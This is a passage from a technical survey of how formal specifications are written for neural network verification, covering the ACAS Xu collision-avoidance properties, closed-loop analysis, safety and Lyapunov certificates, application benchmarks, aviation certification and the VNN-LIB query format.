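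People's labels determine which training images define each pattern, and labelled test images can check the result, so the specification is not entirely circular. With the 99% cut-off, only 24 of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their own, which is statistical evidence that the patterns correspond to real digits. The patterns could also be used to flag inputs for which the network's answer is worth checking, because an input that follows none of them is unlike most of the training data.

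## Aircraft and control properties

Specifications are easier to write for a controller than for an image classifier. A controller's inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can say directly when a given output would be wrong.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified flight hardware. Engineers then trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues used these early prototype networks to test Reluplex in 2017.

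Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The system chooses which network to use based on two more quantities, the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLUs and outputs five scores, one for each piece of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3° per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers select the class with the highest.

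Property 3 concerns a head-on encounter. Its input condition is

> 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and its output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In plain terms, the intruder is about 500 metres away and within 3.4° of straight ahead. It is flying almost exactly towards the aircraft, and both are travelling at more than 1,050 km/h. The network must not advise that all is well. The negated query looks for an input in this box at which no other score is lower than that of "clear of conflict".

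The table summarises all ten properties and the results of Katz and colleagues.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | as in property 1 | "clear" is not the worst advice | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | intruder close ahead, flying towards the aircraft | "clear" is not the best advice | 42 proved |
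| 4 | intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower | "clear" is not the best advice | 42 proved |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right is best | proved |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | "clear" is best | proved |
| 7 | 100 seconds of vertical separation left | no strong turn is best | timeout |
| 8 | 100 seconds left, previous advice weak left | "clear" or weak left is best | refuted |
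| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | strong left is best | proved |
| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 feet away and not ahead | "clear" is best | proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Katz and colleagues had checked 171. Six of the 15 extra instances apply properties 3 and 4 to networks for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for at least a minute. In those cases "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice even with an intruder straight ahead, so a counterexample does not necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

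### Why it became the standard example

The properties describe situations that matter to a pilot, in physical units, and cover much more than a small ball around one data point. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed in the networks' operating range. Brix and colleagues use ACAS Xu as their example of a property more complex than image robustness. However, the property they describe, that a strong turn must never be the worst advice in a head-on encounter, is not among the ten.

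The benchmark's difficulty also roughly suited the tools of the time. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of eight simpler queries about these networks within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds. Where Reluplex proved property 1, it still took an average of 2.7 hours per network. According to Ladner and colleagues, in 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and refuting 47. By then researchers were also using the networks to build harder instances and new monotonic and isomorphic variants.

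A written requirement was not always the right one. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. An aircraft that is already turning may therefore be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. These 35 cases make up most of the competition's 47 refuted instances. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

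### Following the aircraft through time

All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but the system is meant to prevent collisions, which depend on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft moves in response. Researchers call an analysis of the network alone *open-loop*, and an analysis of the network together with the physical system it controls *closed-loop*. Katz and colleagues left closed-loop analysis to future work.

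Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The network gives new advice every second. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation.

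Their method, *backward reachability*, starts from the collisions and works back in time:

1. It divides all possible collisions into small sets, using steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5° for heading. Counting the previous advice and whether the aircraft are also closing vertically, this gives 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, it calculates where the two aircraft were one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is linear and exact.
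3. It rounds these earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on the grid points, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case it has found a complete path from an ordinary starting point to a collision.

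The rounding in step 3 is called *state quantisation*. It gives all states in a grid cell the same advice, so a finite number of network runs covers every state, whatever the network's size or architecture. But it changes the system under analysis, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again.

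Bak and Tran usually found a collision in the original networks in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft is advised to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turns it back into that path. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

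### Why the ten properties could not reveal this

Property 3 shows that a single correct output can have little practical value. In the head-on encounter it covers, the aircraft approach each other at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 20 feet. A proof of property 3 therefore guarantees an alert in an obvious emergency, but too late for any available turn to prevent the near collision.

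The slow aircraft in Bak and Tran's first example gets an alert, so that encounter would satisfy any property that only requires an alert. The encounter from behind is even harder to catch with a single-step property, because whoever writes the property would have to know in advance that a turn is wrong in that exact situation. Working backward from the collision doesn't require this knowledge, because the only specification is that the aircraft must not come too close.

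Random simulation also rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were closing vertically. The fastest aircraft to collide in any of these simulations was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

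### What the finding says about the real system

Bak and Tran analysed an early neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, so their results do not show that the operational system is unsafe, or even that the original lookup table has the same faults. The simulated collision rates are also not estimates of real risk, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, and real traffic is not distributed that way.

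The evidence against the prototype is strong, because the collisions occur in the original networks under ideal conditions, and sensor noise or a manoeuvring intruder would make the task harder. The encounter from behind also shows a weakness in how engineers evaluate such systems. They usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can clearly improve on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

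Bak and Tran also proved the quantised system safe for part of the operating range, where the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. It has two limits, neither of which affects the counterexamples. First, it would apply to a real system only if that system rounded its inputs in the same way. Second, it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

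### A competition for closed-loop systems

Other researchers work forwards from a set of possible states. They enclose every output the controller could give, then every state the physical system could reach next, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. But the enclosures can be loose, like the bounds on a single network, and the error can grow with each step, so an enclosure that contains an unsafe state does not prove that a collision is possible. Bak and Tran's method was so good at finding real collisions because its backward sets are exact for the quantised system.

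Closed-loop verification tools have their own competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural network control systems. In the category's 2025 edition, five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) worked on 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). CORA and NNV also take part in VNN-COMP.

The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks and hardware, so the two years' results are comparable. CORA and NNV were slightly faster than the year before on some benchmarks. On two others, Single Pendulum and Attitude Control, results differed because immrax abstracted the problem differently from the other tools. Such disagreement is more likely in closed-loop verification, where a tool has to model the physical system and the passage of time as well as the network.

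### Certificates that cover every later step

VNN-COMP verifiers check one pass through a network. The competition's control benchmarks therefore express closed-loop properties as conditions on a single time step that together imply a property of all future steps.

A car one metre from a wall and travelling at 30 metres per second has not yet crashed, but no controller can save it. It is therefore not enough for a state to be safe now. We need a region of states from which the system stays safe for ever. Researchers describe such a region with a function V, often a neural network, which is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside. This function is the *safety certificate*. Let x be the current state, f(x) the next state under the controller, and h(x) a function that is positive when the system violates its safety limits. The certificate is valid if every state x satisfies two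 conditions:

> Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
>
> Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition requires the region to contain only safe states, and the second requires every step from inside the region to end inside it. A system that starts in the region therefore stays there for any number of steps. The verifier only has to check a single step, but it must check it from every state in the region, because one state that leads outside could let the system escape.

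*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents nine control tasks built around these conditions, each with two to six state dimensions. The competition uses these tasks as its cersyve benchmark. The benchmark combines the controller, the system's dynamics, the safety limits and the certificate into one network, so an ordinary verifier can check both conditions as two inequalities on the network's output.

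The benchmark includes two certificates for each task, one straight from initial training and one fine-tuned. In 2026 it had 12 instances, and the best three tools proved six and refuted six. That would be consistent with six tasks in which only the fine-tuned certificate is valid, although the competition report does not break the results down this way.

A counterexample in cersyve is a state at which the certificate is wrong. The controller may still be safe from that state, and a different certificate might show this. A proof can also be vacuous, because if V is positive everywhere, the region is empty and both conditions hold trivially. When Yang and colleagues trained certificates on counterexamples, the region tended to shrink, and in some experiments it disappeared. They added a training penalty to counteract this, but an "unsat" result does not indicate how large the region is.

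### Lyapunov stability

Forward invariance allows a drone to circle forever within its safe region. A stronger requirement is that the drone settle at a target state, such as hovering in place. To prove this, researchers look for a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. They choose a box B of states around the target, a threshold c and a rate κ, and verify for every state x in B that

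> if V(x) < c, then V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x) is in B.

With κ = 0.1, for example, V falls by at least a tenth at every step, so after 50 steps it is at most about 0.5% of its initial value. Every path that starts in B with V below c therefore leads to the target. These starting states make up the *region of attraction*, which, as with safety certificates, can be too small to be useful. A V that is above c at almost every state would meet the condition trivially, so Shi and colleagues add a training term that rewards a larger region.

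The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses this method for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which many verifiers do not support, so the proposers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the motion and used it in place of the equations. Each of the 80 instances covers a ring of states in which V lies between two randomly chosen values.

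α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, and Vibecheck both proved 68 instances and refuted 12. No other tool proved a single one, although NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT eight. A proof for one ring guarantees only that V falls at the next step from there. To conclude that the drone reaches its target, one would need proofs for rings that together cover everything down to the target itself.

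### Stronger properties of smaller systems

These properties guarantee more than local robustness does, because a valid certificate covers every state in its region and every later moment, but the systems verified are small. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), which studies a related kind of certificate, identifies network size and the number of state dimensions as the two main bottlenecks. Yang and colleagues needed more than two hours to verify a fairly small certificate for a four-dimensional system.

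Shi and colleagues' results show how quickly verification work can grow. They report the volume of each region of attraction, and the share in the table is that volume divided by the volume of the box B. *Subproblems* are the pieces that α,β-CROWN examined during branch and bound.

| System | Inputs | Region's share of the box | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 seconds |
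| Vehicle following a path, large torque | 2 | 58% | 60,079 | 3.0 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 8.4% | 17,940 | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.0% | 154 million | 49 seconds |
| The same drone with incomplete measurements | 8 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 48 minutes |

The shares are small partly because a rounded region can't fill much of a box with many dimensions. Even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. Still, the last controller's guarantee covers only about a thousandth of the states its designers wanted to cover. The best earlier method took 8.9 hours to verify a region 164 times smaller.

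The simplified dynamics are a more serious limitation for conclusions about a real drone. A proof in LSNC-ReLU applies only to a drone that moves exactly as the learned network predicts. Extending it to the drone's equations of motion would require bounding the difference between the next state the network predicts and the one the equations give, calculating how much that difference could change V, and requiring V to fall by more than this amount at every step. The benchmark's description gives no such bound. In their own experiments, Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying the equations directly, although the equations are still only a model of the drone. They can do this because α,β-CROWN can bound sines and cosines.

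The accuracy of the dynamics hardly matters for comparing verifiers. Unlike image benchmarks, these benchmarks test how well a verifier splits a large input region with few dimensions. But results on one control benchmark do not reliably predict results on another. NeuralSAT settled every cersyve instance and none in LSNC-ReLU, although both benchmarks consist of small ReLU networks with at most six inputs.

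## Properties taken from the requirements of an application

The engineers of ACAS Xu supplied sensible properties, but checking them one at a time could not rule out collisions. Similarly, whenever someone turns a requirement on a whole system into a property of one network, proving the property may not guarantee that the system meets the requirement.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake. A network detects obstacles in camera images, and a controller brakes when one is close. The requirement on the system is easy to write:

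> at all times, if the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ.

This condition is about distances, but the network receives pixels. To turn it into a property of the network, someone would have to define which images show an obstacle, which poses the same difficulty as defining a dog or a pedestrian. Seshia and some of the same colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system requirement, but these constraints only indicated where to search for counterexamples.

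Cordeiro and colleagues set out what a complete argument would need:

1. The network, as a function on lists of numbers, has a certain property.
2. Any network with this property behaves as intended once the program has converted real quantities into its inputs, and its outputs back again.
3. Any component that behaves as intended makes the whole program meet its requirement.

A verifier proves only step 1. Step 2 can cause problems even with a yes-or-no input, which a program might encode as 1 or 0. Treating the two values as separate cases adds to the verifier's computation, so researchers usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

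### The remaining life of an aircraft bearing

Collins Aerospace proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark based on one of its applications. The benchmark has three convolutional ReLU networks of different sizes, which output a number instead of a label. They estimate the *remaining useful life* of a mechanical part from sensor readings taken over a window of time, so that mechanics can service the part when it needs it instead of on a fixed schedule. The data came from bearings.

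Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

- *Robustness*: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs around a test point change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a test point.
- *If-then*: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements". The list omits the main functional requirement, that the estimate be close to the bearing's true remaining life. Stating this requirement for all inputs would take a formula for the true life. The if-then properties come closest to it, because they use an expert's expectation instead of the true value.

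The original requirements were also broader than the properties the verifier checked. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced global properties with local ones at the points of the test dataset so that existing tools could handle them. They left calculating how much this approximation could miss to future work.

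A local monotonicity check, which compares shifted inputs only with the test point, could miss a clear violation. Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 100 hours left at a test point, 80 hours when a wear reading rises by 5%, and 95 hours when it rises by 10%. The check passes because neither shifted estimate is above 100, yet the estimate rises by 15 hours between the two shifts while the bearing gets worse. The global property would catch this, but it compares every pair of inputs and needs two copies of the network. The local check needs only one copy because the output at the test point is a known number.

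The same application was the test case for *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint report by Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet some of its main certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The estimates were for maintenance on the ground, where a wrong answer is less immediately dangerous than in a cockpit.

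The word "robustness" has different meanings in aviation and verification research. In aviation, according to Cofer (2023) in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, *robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. What verification researchers call local robustness, which concerns small changes around training points, is called *stability* in aviation.

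### Networks inside databases and video players

The NN4Sys benchmark contains networks that replace parts of ordinary computer systems. Two of its eleven networks are *learned indexes*, which replace a database index by predicting a record's position from its key, such as a customer number.

Suppose a sorted table holds key 5,000 at position 120 and the next key, 5,010, at position 121. A specification could require a prediction between 20 and 220 for every key from 5,000 to 5,010. The database would then have to search only those positions to find a record or establish that it does not exist. The benchmark's specifications are long lists that pair intervals of keys with intervals of allowed positions.

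This is a rare case in which the right answer is completely defined, because the table gives the correct position for every key. A programmer could also test all the existing keys by running the network on each one, so the proof is valuable for the missing keys. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) points out that a learned index can return anything for those keys.

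The verified network differs from the original index, which used a tree of networks to make precise predictions. The first network's output determined which network to run next, and verifiers did not support this switch. In 2021 the proposers joined the networks with hand-crafted layers, so a proof about the combined network could also apply to the tree if those layers reproduced the switch correctly. Later they trained one larger network to replace the whole tree. Its weights are different and it may make errors on different keys, so a proof about it implies nothing about the tree. An engineer who wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the larger network.

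Four more networks estimate *cardinality*, the number of rows that a database query will return, and five choose the quality of a video stream. Their specifications limit the prediction error and require monotonicity. For cardinality, monotonicity follows from logic, since extending a search from customers aged 30 to 40 to those aged 30 to 50 cannot reduce the number of matches. A counterexample therefore proves that the network has made an error. For video, choosing a higher quality when the connection improves is a sensible design rule, but a designer might have reasons to make exceptions, so a counterexample proves only that the network departs from the rule.

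### Power flow and its four constraints

The operator of an electricity grid has to decide how much each generator should produce. *AC optimal power flow* is the problem of finding the cheapest settings that meet demand without violating physical laws or equipment limits. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts these settings from the active and reactive load, the two components of demand in an alternating-current grid. Ladner and colleagues list four types of constraint:

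- *Power balance*: the net power at each node equals the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it.
- *Thermal limits*: the flow on each line stays within that line's limits.
- *Generation bounds*: each generator's active and reactive output stays within its limits.
- *Voltage bounds*: the size of each voltage stays within its limits.

The proposers added a second part to the network that calculates how far a prediction violates each constraint. This calculation includes the sines and cosines that the file format could not represent. The specification then limits the worst violation for all loads near a chosen load.

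The property keeps much of the original problem but omits the cost of electricity, so a network that always chose expensive but feasible settings would pass. It also allows a small violation of the power balance equation, because a trained network will almost never satisfy an equation exactly.

The set of inputs is less faithful to the application. Each specification starts from a load known to have a feasible solution and then varies that load. The proposers acknowledge that this perturbation "does not exactly match physical laws". If some of the varied loads have no feasible solution, a counterexample at one of them would not show an error in the network.

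The proposers also adjusted the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This produces instances of useful difficulty, but a grid operator would not necessarily accept the resulting threshold. To use the result in practice, an engineer would have to replace both numbers with values from the grid and run the verifier again.

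### What surveys of specifications include

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into three groups: geometric ones such as local robustness, hyperproperties, and domain-specific ones that depend on what the data mean. The Collins benchmark's properties fall into more than one group. Robustness is geometric, the if-then ranges are domain-specific, and monotonicity is a hyperproperty unless one of the two inputs is fixed.

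The survey by Seshia and colleagues has finer categories, which also overlap. The table lists most of them, and its last column shows whether an ordinary verifier query about one run of one network can express the property.

| Type | Example | Ordinary query? |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | a car keeps its distance from obstacles | no, it needs a model of the car and the road |
| Local robustness | small noise does not change a label | yes |
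| Input-output relation | given sensor ranges imply a range of bearing life | yes |
| Semantic invariance | moving a car within an image does not hide it | only with a formula or network for the movement |
| Monotonicity | a higher income never hurts a loan application | at one fixed input, or with two copies |
| Fairness across groups | approval rates do not depend on a sensitive attribute | no, it concerns probabilities |
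| Input distribution | new inputs resemble the training data | no, it concerns probabilities |
| Behaviour over time | a network with memory never enters a bad state | only for a fixed number of steps |
| Learning algorithm | the training program contains no errors | no, it concerns a different program |

Seshia and colleagues suggest a way to connect system requirements to networks. Let s describe a scene in meaningful terms, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let R(s) be the image of that scene. A network N is *semantically robust* if

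> for all similar scenes s and s′, N(R(s)) is similar to N(R(s′)).

The image generators in the competition's taxiing benchmark work this way, with a trained network as R. With this definition, the difficulties become making R produce realistic images and choosing which scenes count as similar.

### Better outputs, the same norm balls

An application often determines which errors matter. A self-driving car may be able to tolerate mistaking a dog for a cat, but not a car for a tree. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write such a requirement as a limit on the expected distance between the true label i and the network's answer:

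> sum over all labels j of d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ 0.23,

where P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j, and d(i, j) measures how different the two labels are in meaning. Suppose that d is 0.1 between a truck and a car, and 0.9 between a truck and a cat. An output of 60% truck and 40% cat for an image of a truck gives 0.36 and fails, although "truck" is still the top label. An output of 30% truck and 70% car gives 0.07 and passes, although the top label is wrong.

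They also limited the expected error in the sum of two handwritten digits, as an accounting system might require. Here two mistakes can cancel out, for example if the network reads a 3 as a 4 and a 7 as a 6. Their third specification was the pendulum rule that Albarghouthi mentions: a network that predicts the pendulum's next state must never predict a gain in energy. With mass m, length l, height h, angular velocity ω and gravity g, the energy is

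> E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

None of these conditions is linear in the network's outputs, so Qin and colleagues enclosed the exponentials and squares in simpler shapes, much as verifiers do with ReLUs. The looseness of this approximation depended on the specification. For the specification about label meanings on CIFAR-10, less than 0.9% of the test images had neither a proof nor a counterexample at radii up to 6/255. For the one about sums of digits, this share was about 13% at 6/255, probably because its formula multiplies probabilities.

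For the pendulum, the researchers could compare the proofs with a search over a fine grid of 239,000 states. At a radius of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 74% of the test states, and the verifier proved the property for 70%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between these two percentages was 22 points.

Two pendulum networks had similar accuracy in ordinary testing but differed on the energy property. One had been trained with a penalty for violating the energy law. At a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the property for 64% of test states on that network and 35% on the other. When each network predicted 200 steps in a row, the pendulum came to rest in the penalized network's predictions and kept swinging in the other's. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the property is far from a full description of a pendulum, since a network that always predicted a pendulum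 hanging at rest would never violate it.

These specifications take their output conditions, but not their input conditions, from an application. Qin and colleagues wanted to cover every "reasonable" input but found no way to define that set for handwritten digits, so they used norm balls around test points. The objections to the choice of centre, norm and radius still apply.

### Writing the requirement twice

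A requirement also has to influence training, because a network trained only on examples may not satisfy it. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that researchers usually state the property once as a training objective and again as a verifier query, with nothing to ensure that the two agree. Mismatches have occurred even for simple robustness. When the two differ, a network can do well on its training objective and still fail verification.

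One remedy is to generate the training penalty and the verifier query from the same text. A program can translate the condition y ≤ 5 into the penalty max(0, y − 5), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the violation. The specification language Vehicle produces both such penalties and verifier queries. It also lets the user describe how real quantities become network inputs, and it can pass the verified property to Agda, a system for machine-checked proofs, where the user can prove properties of the surrounding program. Vehicle therefore addresses all three steps of the argument above.

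Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than the CAISAR platform. A training penalty only encourages the network to satisfy a property, so the verifier still has to check the result. A common language also cannot establish that the requirement was right. Property 2 of ACAS Xu would have been just as clear in Vehicle, and its violations would still have turned out to be acceptable.

### Requirements in ordinary English

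Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, try to remove the need to write formal specifications by hand. Their system accepts a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", together with an image, and processes them as follows:

1. A large language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a description, draws a box around the beak.
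3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A program writes a specification in which only the pixels in the box may change, and an unmodified verifier checks it.

For tables of data, the system only has to match a word such as "age" to the right column. Elboher and colleagues tested this version on a German credit dataset and the image version on a classifier for 200 bird species, and they judged the translations by hand. They describe a version for sound but did not implement its detector.

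| Step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Extracting the object or column | 85–98% |
| Extracting the operation | 95–100% |
| Finding the column in the credit data | 100% |
| Finding the object in a bird image, one setting | 23–55% |
| Finding the object in a bird image, at least one of the four settings | 83% |

The language models were thus fairly reliable, and finding the object was the main source of error. The 83% is an upper limit for these four settings, since someone would have to recognise the right box. The user could do this in the approval step if the system showed several boxes, but the process would then be less automatic.

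The user approves only the location, so an error in the operation could go unnoticed. In the image version, the language model returns an object and one of nine operations, such as removing the object or adding noise, but no amount. If a user asks whether the label can change when a flower is "noisier", somebody still has to choose the amount of noise, ε. A rectangular box around a beak also includes some pixels outside the beak, and a counterexample may depend on them.

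Even a simple sentence can be ambiguous. Elboher and colleagues translate "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50" by varying one applicant's age up to and including 50. A bank might instead have meant that age should make no difference between any two otherwise identical applicants under 50. That would be a global property, and the system handles only local ones. A proof is only as useful as the translation, so a user would need to see the final query in readable form, ideally with some inputs that it allows and forbids. Elboher and colleagues have not yet studied how well users cope with the system.

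### What counts as evidence in aviation

Certification of ordinary aircraft software relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Cofer explains that neither works for a neural network, because no single weight implements a particular requirement and a few tests can exercise every neuron without revealing unintended behaviour. Checking formal properties is another way to look for such behaviour. In one example from Cofer's presentation, the verifier Marabou confirmed that a collision-avoidance network turns away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

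Regulators have not made such proofs compulsory. *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, lists the evidence that EASA expects, including defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, control of the data, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods satisfy them. So no official rule sets the required size of ε or the share of test points that need a proof.

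The rules are not yet final. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, a standards body, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

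Cofer suggests starting with small networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. Even in the most critical systems, a developer might show that such a network has no unintended behaviour by using formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Networks that process images could not yet meet the same objectives. If Cofer is right, the first proofs to count towards certification would probably concern networks like the ACAS Xu ones rather than the image classifiers that dominate the verification literature.

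## How the file format limits what can be asked

A competition tool can check a requirement only if it is written in VNN-LIB, a text format for specifications. The network comes in a separate ONNX file. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that every verifier had its own format before 2020. The competition has used VNN-LIB since 2021. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of VNN-LIB.

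### A query in version 1.0

The first section checked by hand that a network with two inputs gives y > 0 whenever both inputs are within 0.2 of 0.5. In the style of a sample that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, print for version 1.0, the query is:

```
1  ; both inputs within 0.2 of 0.5
2  (assert (and (<= 0.3 X0) (<= X0 0.7)))
3  (assert (and (<= 0.3 X1) (<= X1 0.7)))
4  (assert (<= Y0 0.0))
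```

Line 1 is a comment. Lines 2 and 3 give the lower and upper limits of the two inputs. Each operator comes before the values it compares, so `(<= 0.3 X0)` means 0.3 ≤ X0. Names that begin with X are inputs and names that begin with Y are outputs, numbered from zero. Line 4 is the negated property, y ≤ 0. No input satisfies all the assertions, so the answer is unsat.

For a classifier with ten labels, line 4 would become an `or` over nine comparisons, and each pixel would need its own limits. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues with 792 inputs and ten classes, a one-line formula becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

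### What version 1.0 left out

A version 1.0 query concerns one network with one input array and one output array. This rules out a direct comparison of two networks, or of two runs of the same network, which all the global properties described earlier need. It also rules out a network that takes an image and a separate list of measurements. A query cannot refer to hidden neurons, so it cannot express Geng and colleagues' activation patterns. The query's writer also cannot specify which kind of number the verifier should assume, such as 32-bit floating point or exact real numbers.

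Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and each team wrote its own program to read the files. Roy and colleagues report that the solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants. What a user could write therefore depended on the tool. Descriptions of the format also differ. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things version 1.0 could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

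The meaning of a query was defined just as informally, partly because it depends on ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

### Moving the question into the network

Researchers got round these limits by adding part of the specification to the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which concerns the taxiing aircraft, is a simple case. Its proposers had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. They wanted to prove that the network's output y stays close to the formula's value:

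> A·x + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

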